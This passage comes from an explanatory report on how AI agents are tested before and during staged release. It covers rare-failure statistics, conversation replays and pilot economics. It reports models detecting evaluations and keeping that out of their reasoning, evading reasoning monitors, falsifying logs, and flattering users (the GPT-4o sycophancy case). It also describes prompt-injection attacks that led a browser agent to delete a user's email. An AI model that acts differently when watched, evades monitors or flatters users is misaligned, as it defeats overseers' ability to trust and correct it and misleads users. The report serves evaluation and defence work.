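| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Without being asked, it rarely mentioned alignment testing except in the tests for scheming. A model can therefore be very good at spotting tests without mentioning them, and a developer who only searches the chain of thought could conclude that it hadn't noticed.

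GPT-5.2 also mistook about one in 19 real conversations for tests. Many of these came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. At the same error rate, the invented shop's agent would misclassify about 1,080 of its 20,000 monthly conversations. But GPT-5.2 gave those answers only because researchers had asked whether the conversations were tests. At the rate the model mentioned testing unprompted, the shop's total would be about four conversations a month.

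Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced such reasoning to a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks. During this stage, the share of samples from a set of safety tests that mentioned alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks like those in the safety tests. A plausible explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model earn a high grade, and the habit then carries over. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that awareness increased during a short training run even after researchers removed every example that showed it from the data.

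Greater awareness of being tested did not reliably improve conduct. In many of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 reasoned more about oversight but misbehaved just as often as before. In one test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model was reasoning less about oversight or had learned to keep that reasoning out of the text.

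Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises more direct evidence about Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features associated with suspicion of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and its rate of misconduct rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that suspicion had been improving its results, though suppressing the features may also have had other effects. Apollo reported that it could not properly assess Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's awareness of being tested was so strong.

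Newer models have not made this easier. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, that finding no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the report's findings on the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That combination is a problem because those monitors are one of the main ways to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested.

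In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau considers whether models notice only obviously fake tests. He knows of no case in which a model spontaneously identified a more convincing one, although he suspects that some exist. He sees the lack of known cases more as a criticism of current tests, which are all fairly unrealistic, than as evidence about when models notice. More realistic tests might still reduce the problem, and real use is the easiest source of realistic material.

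### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast a new model's misconduct before its release. They picked a user's message at random, kept the conversation up to that point and had the unreleased model write a reply to replace the old model's. Other models checked the new replies for known kinds of misconduct and searched for new ones. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast had been.

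GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish these replays from real use. When asked, it classified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The other two measures were also slightly lower for the replays.

OpenAI stops each replay after one reply from the new model, because the rest of the old conversation may not fit that reply. A replay can include a long conversation in which a customer slowly builds up a false story, but the customer was responding to the old model. The replay can't show what the customer would have tried next with the new model.

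OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed substantially, replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

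For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each of 20 kinds of misconduct would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 cases and were no better on average. Where the rate had changed by at least half, they were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much.

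The replays' worst error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live system. Such differences are a bigger worry for agents, since almost everything an agent does depends on what its tools return.

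The researchers therefore tried the method on 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. Another model simulated the tools' responses, because running an unreleased model on live systems could have caused the damage the researchers were trying to predict. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both the judge and the simulator ran on GPT-5.4, so a newer model might detect differences that this judge missed.

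Replays are also unsuited to measuring very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays can also only reproduce requests that people made to the earlier model. If the invented shop lets its agent accept gift cards for the first time, its old conversations won't contain any of the problems that gift cards introduce.

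### One song request, played 25 times

A public trial has the opposite weakness, since its failures are real but often happen only once. Listeners can request songs from Andon's AI-run radio stations. In June 2026, the Gemini-based agent on one station played "Erika", a marching song of Nazi Germany's armed forces. Listeners complained, and the agent apologised on air, saying the song had slipped through as supposed folk music.

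The incident showed that the agent could make this mistake, but not how likely it was to do so. The agent might have played the song in one request out of twenty or every time, and either rate could have produced this incident. Andon could not measure the rate by repeating the request, because the agent's history now contained the complaints and its own apology. As Petersson says, Andon could hardly run a million radio stations to find out either.

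Andon's solution is to copy the deployment by taking the agent's real history up to a chosen moment, cloning its environment, and continuing from there in simulation. The agent then has months of real business behind it instead of a background that a tester invented. Petersson reports that this greatly reduces signs of suspicion, especially in the first few turns. Andon can also restart the copy from the same moment as often as it likes, with a different model each time, which it can't do with the real station.

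Andon replayed the request for "Erika" 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played it in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. So the original incident was not a fluke, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and changing the model would probably help. If the only listener to request the song had asked a station run by GPT-5.5, Andon might never have learned that any of its agents would play it.

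The replay also cast doubt on the apology. In some trials, Gemini acknowledged in its reasoning both the song's history and the need for great care, then played the song anyway. We don't know whether it had recognised the song the first time. But a developer who believed the apology might have tried to teach the model about marching songs, which wouldn't help if it already knows the history and ignores it.

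These percentages measure how each model handles one request, not how often a station would broadcast something offensive. That also depends on how many listeners ask for such songs, and a model that refuses a famous one may play a lesser-known one. A model that refused all 25 times could still play the song up to about one time in ten. The other models also inherited a history that Gemini had created, and a station that Claude had run from the beginning might have had different listeners and habits.

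### What a copy cannot settle

After the copying point, the rest of the world is simulated again. The longer the copy runs, the more of its history consists of simulated suppliers and customers, and the more chances the agent has to notice something odd. This is a small problem for a song request, which the agent answers almost at once, but a much larger one for a cartel or a long fraud, which may develop over hundreds of emails.

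Petersson demonstrated the method on stage with a copy of the San Francisco shop made just before his talk. He asked the copy's agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store. In his experience, models that suspect a simulation readily say so. That may be true of the models he has seen, but the denial is weak evidence that this agent suspected nothing. It had the records of a real shop, so this was the natural answer, and a model that suspected a test could have given the same answer if it thought its testers wanted a denial.

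Comparing behaviour would be more convincing. OpenAI did this by replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misconduct were close to those in real use. Andon could copy the shop as it was a month ago, run the same model from that point several times and check whether the real agent's decisions fall within the range of the copies'. If the copies treated refunds or suppliers quite differently, something about the simulation would be affecting them, whatever they said about it.

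Copying a business also means copying its customers' messages. Gemini's apology thanked a listener by name, and the shop's agent had interviewed people for jobs. These people chose to deal with a radio station or a shop, and may not expect anyone to reuse their words in experiments or send them to other AI companies whose models are being compared. Petersson's talk does not discuss this.

OpenAI removed names and other identifying details automatically, used only conversations from people who allow it to improve its models with their data, and published only totals. It also left out temporary chats and business customers. These precautions make the sample less representative, and outside researchers still can't see the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of older conversations that users had agreed to publish. Forecasts based on it were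 off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

The invented shop could ask customers for permission to replay their conversations. Most honest customers might agree, but someone trying to get a refund with a false story has good reason to refuse, and those conversations are among the ones the shop would most want to replay.

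## How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

The arithmetic that limits what 25 refused song requests can prove also applies to any other test record without failures. It explains how a failure can be absent from thousands of tests and then appear in the first week of public use.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its conversations, and no conversation affects another. It gets through one conversation without failing with probability 1 − *p*, through two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is therefore

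1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the invented shop's agent breaks its refund limit once in 400 conversations on average, a test of 400 conversations still has a 37% chance of finding no violation.

A developer whose test found no failures wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no failures, 3/*n* is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

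After 1,000 trials without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. It could also be zero, and a developer can't tell which from those trials alone. A developer needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

The failure rate is also uncertain after a single observed failure. The shop's one excessive refund in 400 simulated conversations suggested about 50 a month in real use, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one to about 280 a month.

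The formula is the same for real and simulated customers, but a laboratory can simulate 30,000 conversations far sooner than a small pilot can collect them. The laboratory can therefore run more trials until general release. After that, public use provides far more, at least for the largest AI companies, whose models handle billions of requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about events so unlikely that developers could hardly hope to observe them in testing.

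The formula also assumes that somebody notices each failure. If staff and customers notice only one in ten, the shop needs about 300,000 conversations instead of 30,000 for the same chance of learning about a 1-in-10,000 failure. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misconduct and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 230,000. But they assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so they could rule out only misconduct more common than about 1 in 35,000.

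### A hundred attacks

Attacks succeed far more often than ordinary conversations go wrong. The average success rate in Gray Swan's two contests was roughly 3.3% per attempt. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one breach.

Real attempts are not independent. On the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, a hundred strong attempts beat Claude Opus 4.5 only 63% of the time, whereas independent attempts with the same 4.7% chance of success each would have succeeded about 99% of the time. This is probably because some targets are much harder than others, so a failed attempt is evidence that the next one on the same target will fail too. In an extreme case, if half of all targets were unbreakable and the other half gave way in 6.6% of attempts, the average success rate would be 3.3%, but a hundred attempts on each target would breach only about half of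 them.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. Attackers learn from refusals and copy messages that worked, so later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones. The 97% figure is therefore a useful warning about repeated attempts, but a poor forecast for any particular agent.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence when the trials aren't independent. If the shop runs 50 scripted conversations 20 times each without a failure, it has 1,000 results. But if failure depends mostly on the script, those results amount to only about 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 6% than 0.3%.

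### Which conversations to test

Even independent tests give the wrong failure rate if they contain the wrong mixture of requests. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) addresses this problem for conventional software by defining a program's operational profile, which is the inputs it will receive and how often each will occur. If testers pick cases at random in those proportions, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in use.

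In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. The testers had 500 test cases to distribute and, following the profile, assigned 85 of them (17%) to the handling of fax calls. Testers can also adjust the proportions to spend more time on critical operations.

Suppose the shop's agent mishandles 0.1% of ordinary refunds and 10% of refunds to gift cards. If gift cards account for 2% of requests, the overall failure rate is about 0.3%. After Christmas their share rises to 20%, and the same agent fails on about 2.1% of requests, seven times as often as before.

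A thousand tests in the pre-Christmas proportions would include only 20 gift card refunds. Even if the agent handled all 20 correctly, it might still mishandle up to 14% of gift card refunds in general. The shop could instead test 500 gift card refunds and then weight the results by real use. That would give a much better estimate for gift cards, but somebody would have to know that customers use them.

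Musa thinks the profile is usually not difficult to find, because the business side of a company often has the data, or an earlier release can supply it. His view is more convincing for a telephone service with a fixed list of operations than for an agent that customers can write anything to. A pilot can supply the missing profile, which may be more useful to the shop than the pilot's count of failures.

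Failure rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misconduct varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but a pilot's failure rate still may not hold the following year.

### What a long clean run is worth

Someone might hope that an agent which has worked perfectly for long enough has proved itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show how little such a record can prove. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

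*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. One standard for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For even odds that the program will run a billion hours without failing, the observer would first need to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

If we count conversations instead of hours, a shop whose pilot had 1,000 conversations without a failure would have only about a 5% chance of getting through the 20,000 in its first month without one. This estimate is pessimistic because a real developer already knows something about the agent. But Littlewood and Strigini reply that most of the confidence then has to come from that prior knowledge. If engineers want a median of a million hours before the first failure and can test for only a thousand,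 they essentially have to believe the system is that reliable before they start testing.

A good history with similar products could support such a belief. If a company's last *n* releases were all safe and we know nothing else, the expected chance that the next will be safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe releases, the expected chance of an unsafe one is therefore still 1/7. Even this estimate assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, and a new model may not.

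Repairs improve reliability less and less as testing continues. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because testers had found the common faults first. In a separate set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the program for a long time again before they can trust it.

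Adding a second check probably reduces failures by less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a confusing story that misleads an agent is more likely than average to mislead the model checking it. If the agent pays a wrong refund once in 1,000 conversations and the checker misses one wrong refund in 1,000, the two together will probably fail more often than once in a million conversations.

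Testing is still useful for a shop. A developer can test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which may be low enough for small refunds. The argument applies to much stronger claims, such as that an agent will never give away customers' data.

### The attacker needs only one flaw

Defending an agent is harder than finding a single failure, because an attacker may find a flaw that the defender missed.

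In the 2001 essay *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year and can expect to find one bug in the first year. Brian, who defends the system for the British Army, has the equivalent of 10 million hours. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's.

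Those figures contain an error. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs, and his chance of having found Paddy's is about 1%. The correction strengthens the argument, since a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources would nearly always miss the bug the attacker found.

The result depends on all the bugs being equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, Brian and Paddy will both tend to find the easy ones first, and Brian will have repaired many of the bugs Paddy is likely to meet. Attacks on agents seem to overlap a lot in this way, since many messages that beat one model in Gray Swan's contests also beat others. A defender who collects known attacks therefore does better than Brian, but remains exposed to an attacker with an unusual idea.

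Anderson also considers three things that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy would then need only a hundred volunteers. Second, one repair may remove many bugs. Third, engineers can make the critical part of the system small enough to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that this would happen in commercial operating systems, because it would make application developers' work harder. The shop can do it more easily. Nobody can check every story that might persuade a language model to request a refund above $100, but a payment program that refuses all such refunds is short enough to check completely.

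### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A model may refuse two requests in a test even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict failures at a much larger scale, even from a test with no failures.

The researchers estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. They can run the same request many times or, if the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and rank the requests. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as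 the score rises, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores. A test of 1,000 requests gives a rough elicitation probability for a one-in-1,000 request, and they extend the line to predict the probability for a one-in-100,000 request.

Each request has its own probability *pᵢ*, so the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the requests together. In the experiments this total risk was sometimes high even when no single request was likely to succeed.

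Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

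A forecast can be off by a factor of ten, so if it is 1% for the worst request, the true figure could easily be 0.1% or 10%. Such a forecast is accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but not to predict how often.

The experiments also did not test the change that matters most when an agent is released to the public, which is a change in the requests it receives. The test and "deployment" requests came from the same source, the attackers did not adapt, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues suggest getting representative requests from past conversations or a small beta test, but acknowledge that people may still change what they ask as they learn what the model can do.

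In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real messages from the WildChat collection that had been marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this can happen when the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of message, because the forecast then reflects only the other kinds.

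They built such a case with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the messages, so a test of 44 messages usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Drawing the test messages only from the mildest family of attacks increased the squared forecasting error more than fourfold. Jones and colleagues had generated the requests about each substance from a single instruction, which may have made those requests more alike than real messages and so easier to forecast.

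Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its riskiest responses fall closer to the line. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer. This did not happen in the 8,064 longer answers they sampled from each of their larger trained models.

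In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a rare failure occurs by repeatedly shifting computing time towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which makes sense for safety because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

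All these methods need somebody to name the failure first, so they would not have revealed the shop's gift card problem.

### What a pilot can rule out

The table applies the two formulas to pilots in which nothing went wrong. The calculations assume that conversations are independent, that the pilot's customers are typical of later ones, and that staff notice every failure. The third column is based on the shop's volume of 20,000 conversations a month.

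| Clean conversations | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month at that rate | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure would have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 | Almost 100% |

A pilot of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly reveal a failure that happens once in 100 conversations, whether or not anyone had thought of it beforehand, but it is a poor test for much rarer failures. Andon's San Francisco shop made 512 sales in about three and a half months. Even if every sale had gone perfectly, up to 0.6% of future sales might still go wrong.

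Waiting longer has limits too. If the invented shop sent 5% of its customers to the agent, it would need two and a half years to collect 30,000 conversations. By then it would probably have changed the model, and those conversations would be much weaker evidence about the new one.

Some failures are too severe to wait for. Suppose the agent would send someone the addresses of all the shop's customers once in a million conversations. At 20,000 conversations a month, this would happen about once in four years. The shop would need three million clean conversations, or twelve and a half years, to rule out that rate, and if the pilot revealed the problem, the addresses would already have leaked. Replays can miss rare failures too, since a million of them would have only about a 10% chance of showing a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

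For such failures, the shop can create the dangerous situation on purpose in a copy of its system with invented addresses. It can also restrict the agent to the current customer's record so that it can't send out everyone's.

It can also learn from near misses. If the payment program blocks every refund above $100 and records the attempt, 20 blocked requests in 20,000 conversations show that the model's failure rate is 0.1%, without costing the shop anything. But this works only for limits somebody thought to set. The payment system the shop's engineer connected in launch week had no limit, so it would have paid those 20 refunds and recorded them as ordinary transactions.

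## The economics of widening access in stages

A pilot costs money even if nothing goes wrong. Whether it is worth running depends on how often the agent fails, how likely anyone is to notice, how much each failure costs, and how many people will use the agent afterwards.

### One stage in figures

Suppose a retail chain, much larger than the invented shop, expects its agent to have *N* conversations in its first year. Before that it runs a pilot of *n* conversations. A flaw makes the agent fail in a fraction *p* of them, staff notice each failure with probability *d*, and each failure costs *L*. The average loss during the pilot is

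*n* × *p* × *L*

The chance that staff notice at least one failure comes from the detection formula, with *p* × *d* in place of *p*:

1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ

If nobody repairs the flaw, it costs *N* × *p* × *L* after launch.

Suppose an agent fails once in every 10,000 conversations and each failure loses $200. A pilot of 20,000 conversations would have two failures on average and lose $400. If each failure has an even chance of being noticed, the pilot has about a 63% chance of revealing the flaw, which would otherwise cost $100,000 over 5 million conversations after launch. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

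| Failure rate | Average loss in the pilot | Chance that staff notice | Loss after launch without a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $4 | 1% | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $40 | 10% | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $400 | 63% | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4,000 | Almost 100% | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $40,000 | Almost 100% | $10 million |

If each failure costs $200, the chain can afford most of the flaws that the pilot misses. But if a data leak costs $2 million and happens once in a million conversations, leaks would cost the chain $10 million after launch, and the pilot would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

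Better detection can substitute for more customers. If staff checked every refund against the returned goods and so noticed every failure, the chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 flaw would rise from 63% to 86%. Doubling the number of customers would have the same effect, but it would also double the losses.

The $100,000 is an overestimate for a company that keeps watching its agent after launch. It takes 1/*d* failures on average for somebody to notice one, so the loss by then is *L*/*d*, or $400, whatever the failure rate. For the 1-in-10,000 flaw, most of the loss comes between noticing the flaw and repairing it. At 5 million conversations a year, the agent handles about 13,700 a day, so a repair that takes two weeks adds about $3,800. The total of about $4,200 assumes that staff act on the first report and don't put it down to chance.

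A pilot is therefore valuable partly because it slows the losses while people work out what is wrong. If a flaw appears in one conversation in 100 and takes two weeks to repair, the losses over that time are about $384,000 at full volume, compared with $28,000 in a pilot with 1,000 conversations a day.

### When a trick gets out

The failure rate in a pilot may also be a poor guide to the rate after launch. Suppose the chain accepts the 1-in-10,000 flaw, and a customer then publishes wording that triggers it. If the rate increases a hundredfold, the expected loss over the year rises from $100,000 to $10 million. A pilot ten times as large would have measured the original rate more accurately, but the forecast would still have been too low by a factor of 100.

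A spending cap limits losses whatever the failure rate. While the trick is circulating, the chain loses about $27,400 a day. If the payment software stops automatic refunds each day once it has paid out $2,000 for goods that nobody has sent back, the chain can lose at most $28,000 over a two-week repair. The cap will delay some legitimate refunds on busy days.

Human approval is more expensive. Suppose 5% of conversations lead to a refund large enough to need a clerk's approval, each check costs $1, and the clerks stop 95% of the wrong refunds. The checks cost $250,000 a year. At the original failure rate, they prevent only $95,000 in losses, so the chain would save money without them. Once the trick is public, they prevent $9.5 million in losses. The chain could normally leave approval off and switch it on when refunds rise suddenly, if it has already trained the clerks.

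More testing can lower the failure rate and may reveal a trick that makes the agent fail before a customer finds it. Testing should get more of the budget when the damage can't be capped, for instance when the agent makes a false statement to a customer.

### What each method costs

Real budgets are scarce, and the available figures measure different things. The red team's cost in the table is an assumption.

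| Method | Outlay | What it found | Costs outside the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried red team | $32,000 for two people over four weeks, at $100 an hour | Depends on their skill and instructions | Usually none |
| Prize contest | $171,800 in prizes in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest | Over 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models, many of them repeats | Entrants' unpaid time |
| Staff pilot | Small sums in Anthropic's office, such as $200 lost to one false claim | Unwise discounts, sales below cost, an invented payment account | Colleagues' time |
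| Outside pilot | More than $1,000 in the newsroom; about $6,000 at the Stockholm café, by Petersson's figures | Surrender to forged documents; over-ordering | Time of journalists, suppliers and officials |

The contest paid $171,800 in prizes, or $2.77 per successful attack, but a company would have to pay more for the same work from people who didn't enjoy it. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts. If each took two minutes and an hour of their time is worth $20, they contributed about $1.2 million in labour, seven times the prize money. The organisers also had to build the scenarios and judge the results.

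An outside pilot can cost less in cash than a month of professional testing. But the losses at Andon's café and shop are a poor estimate of what it costs to find failures, because they include ordinary business costs and the money also bought information about customer demand.

The order of the tests matters more than the price per failure. A red team can remove the obvious flaws before a pilot so that customers don't encounter them, and it can try severe attacks on invented data.

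### A browser agent and its first thousand users

Anthropic has published more figures about a staged release than most companies have. In August 2025 it gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers an agent that could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in Chrome. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that internal tests can't fully reproduce what people ask for, which websites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. The company wanted real examples to train its models and the classifiers that screen for attacks.

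The developer already knew that the agent was seriously vulnerable to hidden instructions. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences. One email, posing as a message from the user's employer, got the agent to delete the user's emails without asking. The defences reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific kinds of attack, such as form fields that a person can't see, they reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

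Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that it was wise to release such an agent without complete protection. The figure applied to an experimental mode in which the agent acted without asking, and Anthropic did not recommend that mode. By default, users gave permission for each site and confirmed purchases and other risky actions. Anthropic also blocked financial sites and asked for testers whose work was not sensitive. These limits are a good defense of the pilot because they reduced the possible loss per failure, but they would not have justified opening an unrestricted agent to everyone.

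The same limits made the pilot less informative. Users who can't open a bank's website can't reveal how the agent behaves there. Criminals also had little reason to plant instructions on web pages to target only 1,000 people, though millions of users would make the effort worthwhile. A browser agent can therefore face few attacks during a pilot and many more after launch, even if nobody publishes a way to attack it.

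In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It had tested four models against a program that combined known attack techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards in the software around the model, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 7.6% under the old safeguards. The same change cut the rate for the older Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards. Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

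That test turned out to be too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that the company retired a pilot-era evaluation because none of its attacks succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra safeguards. On a harder set of attacks from professional red teamers, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time. The 1.4% and 16.7% rates are not exactly comparable because the attacks, settings and grading all differed. But a company that used the lower figure to decide how many people to admit could have underestimated the risk about twelvefold.

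Newer models did much better on the harder set. Before extra safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 17.6% against Opus 4.5. With all the safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in situations that Anthropic rated low severity. An Anthropic help page gives a figure below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but that figure is not comparable because it comes from a test of known techniques.

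Anthropic then opened the extension to every paid plan. It also changed the default so that a classifier, not the user, approves actions that look safe. The pilot's users worked under a different rule, so their experience is little help in estimating how many harmful actions the classifier will miss.

It is also hard to tell how much the pilot contributed to the improvement. Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks from automated attackers, hired red teamers and monitoring of real use, but it doesn't report how many came from each. The falling attack rates show that the defences improved during a year of staged access, but the agent might have been just as safe if the company had spent that year testing it internally.

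### A trial that users liked

The stage model depends on someone recognizing a failure when it occurs. This condition did not hold for an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was running in ChatGPT as a chatbot, not as an agent with a shop or a browser, but the case is unusually well documented.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and ratings and behaviour from a small group of ordinary users suggested that they liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that it felt slightly off. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good.

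The trial's measures had the same bias as the training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial also counted such ratings. When a flattered user gave a thumbs-up, the failure counted as a success. In the model, *d* was close to zero for this measure, so a trial with ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident. The safety tests that could block a release also helped little, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

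OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing the update to the whole public revealed the problem within days, but it also exposed a huge number of people to a problem that a few employees had already sensed.

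Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers' impressions. OpenAI came to a similar view and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to give spot checks more weight and to add an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give direct feedback. Written comments should reveal more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though people who volunteer to try an early version may be more forgiving than the general public.

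This is partly hindsight. Testers probably feel that many updates that turn out to be fine are slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. Pausing only long enough to test the doubt would cause less delay. If a tester thinks the model agrees too readily, colleagues can give it a few hundred bad ideas and count how many it praises.

### Two personal agents in one autumn

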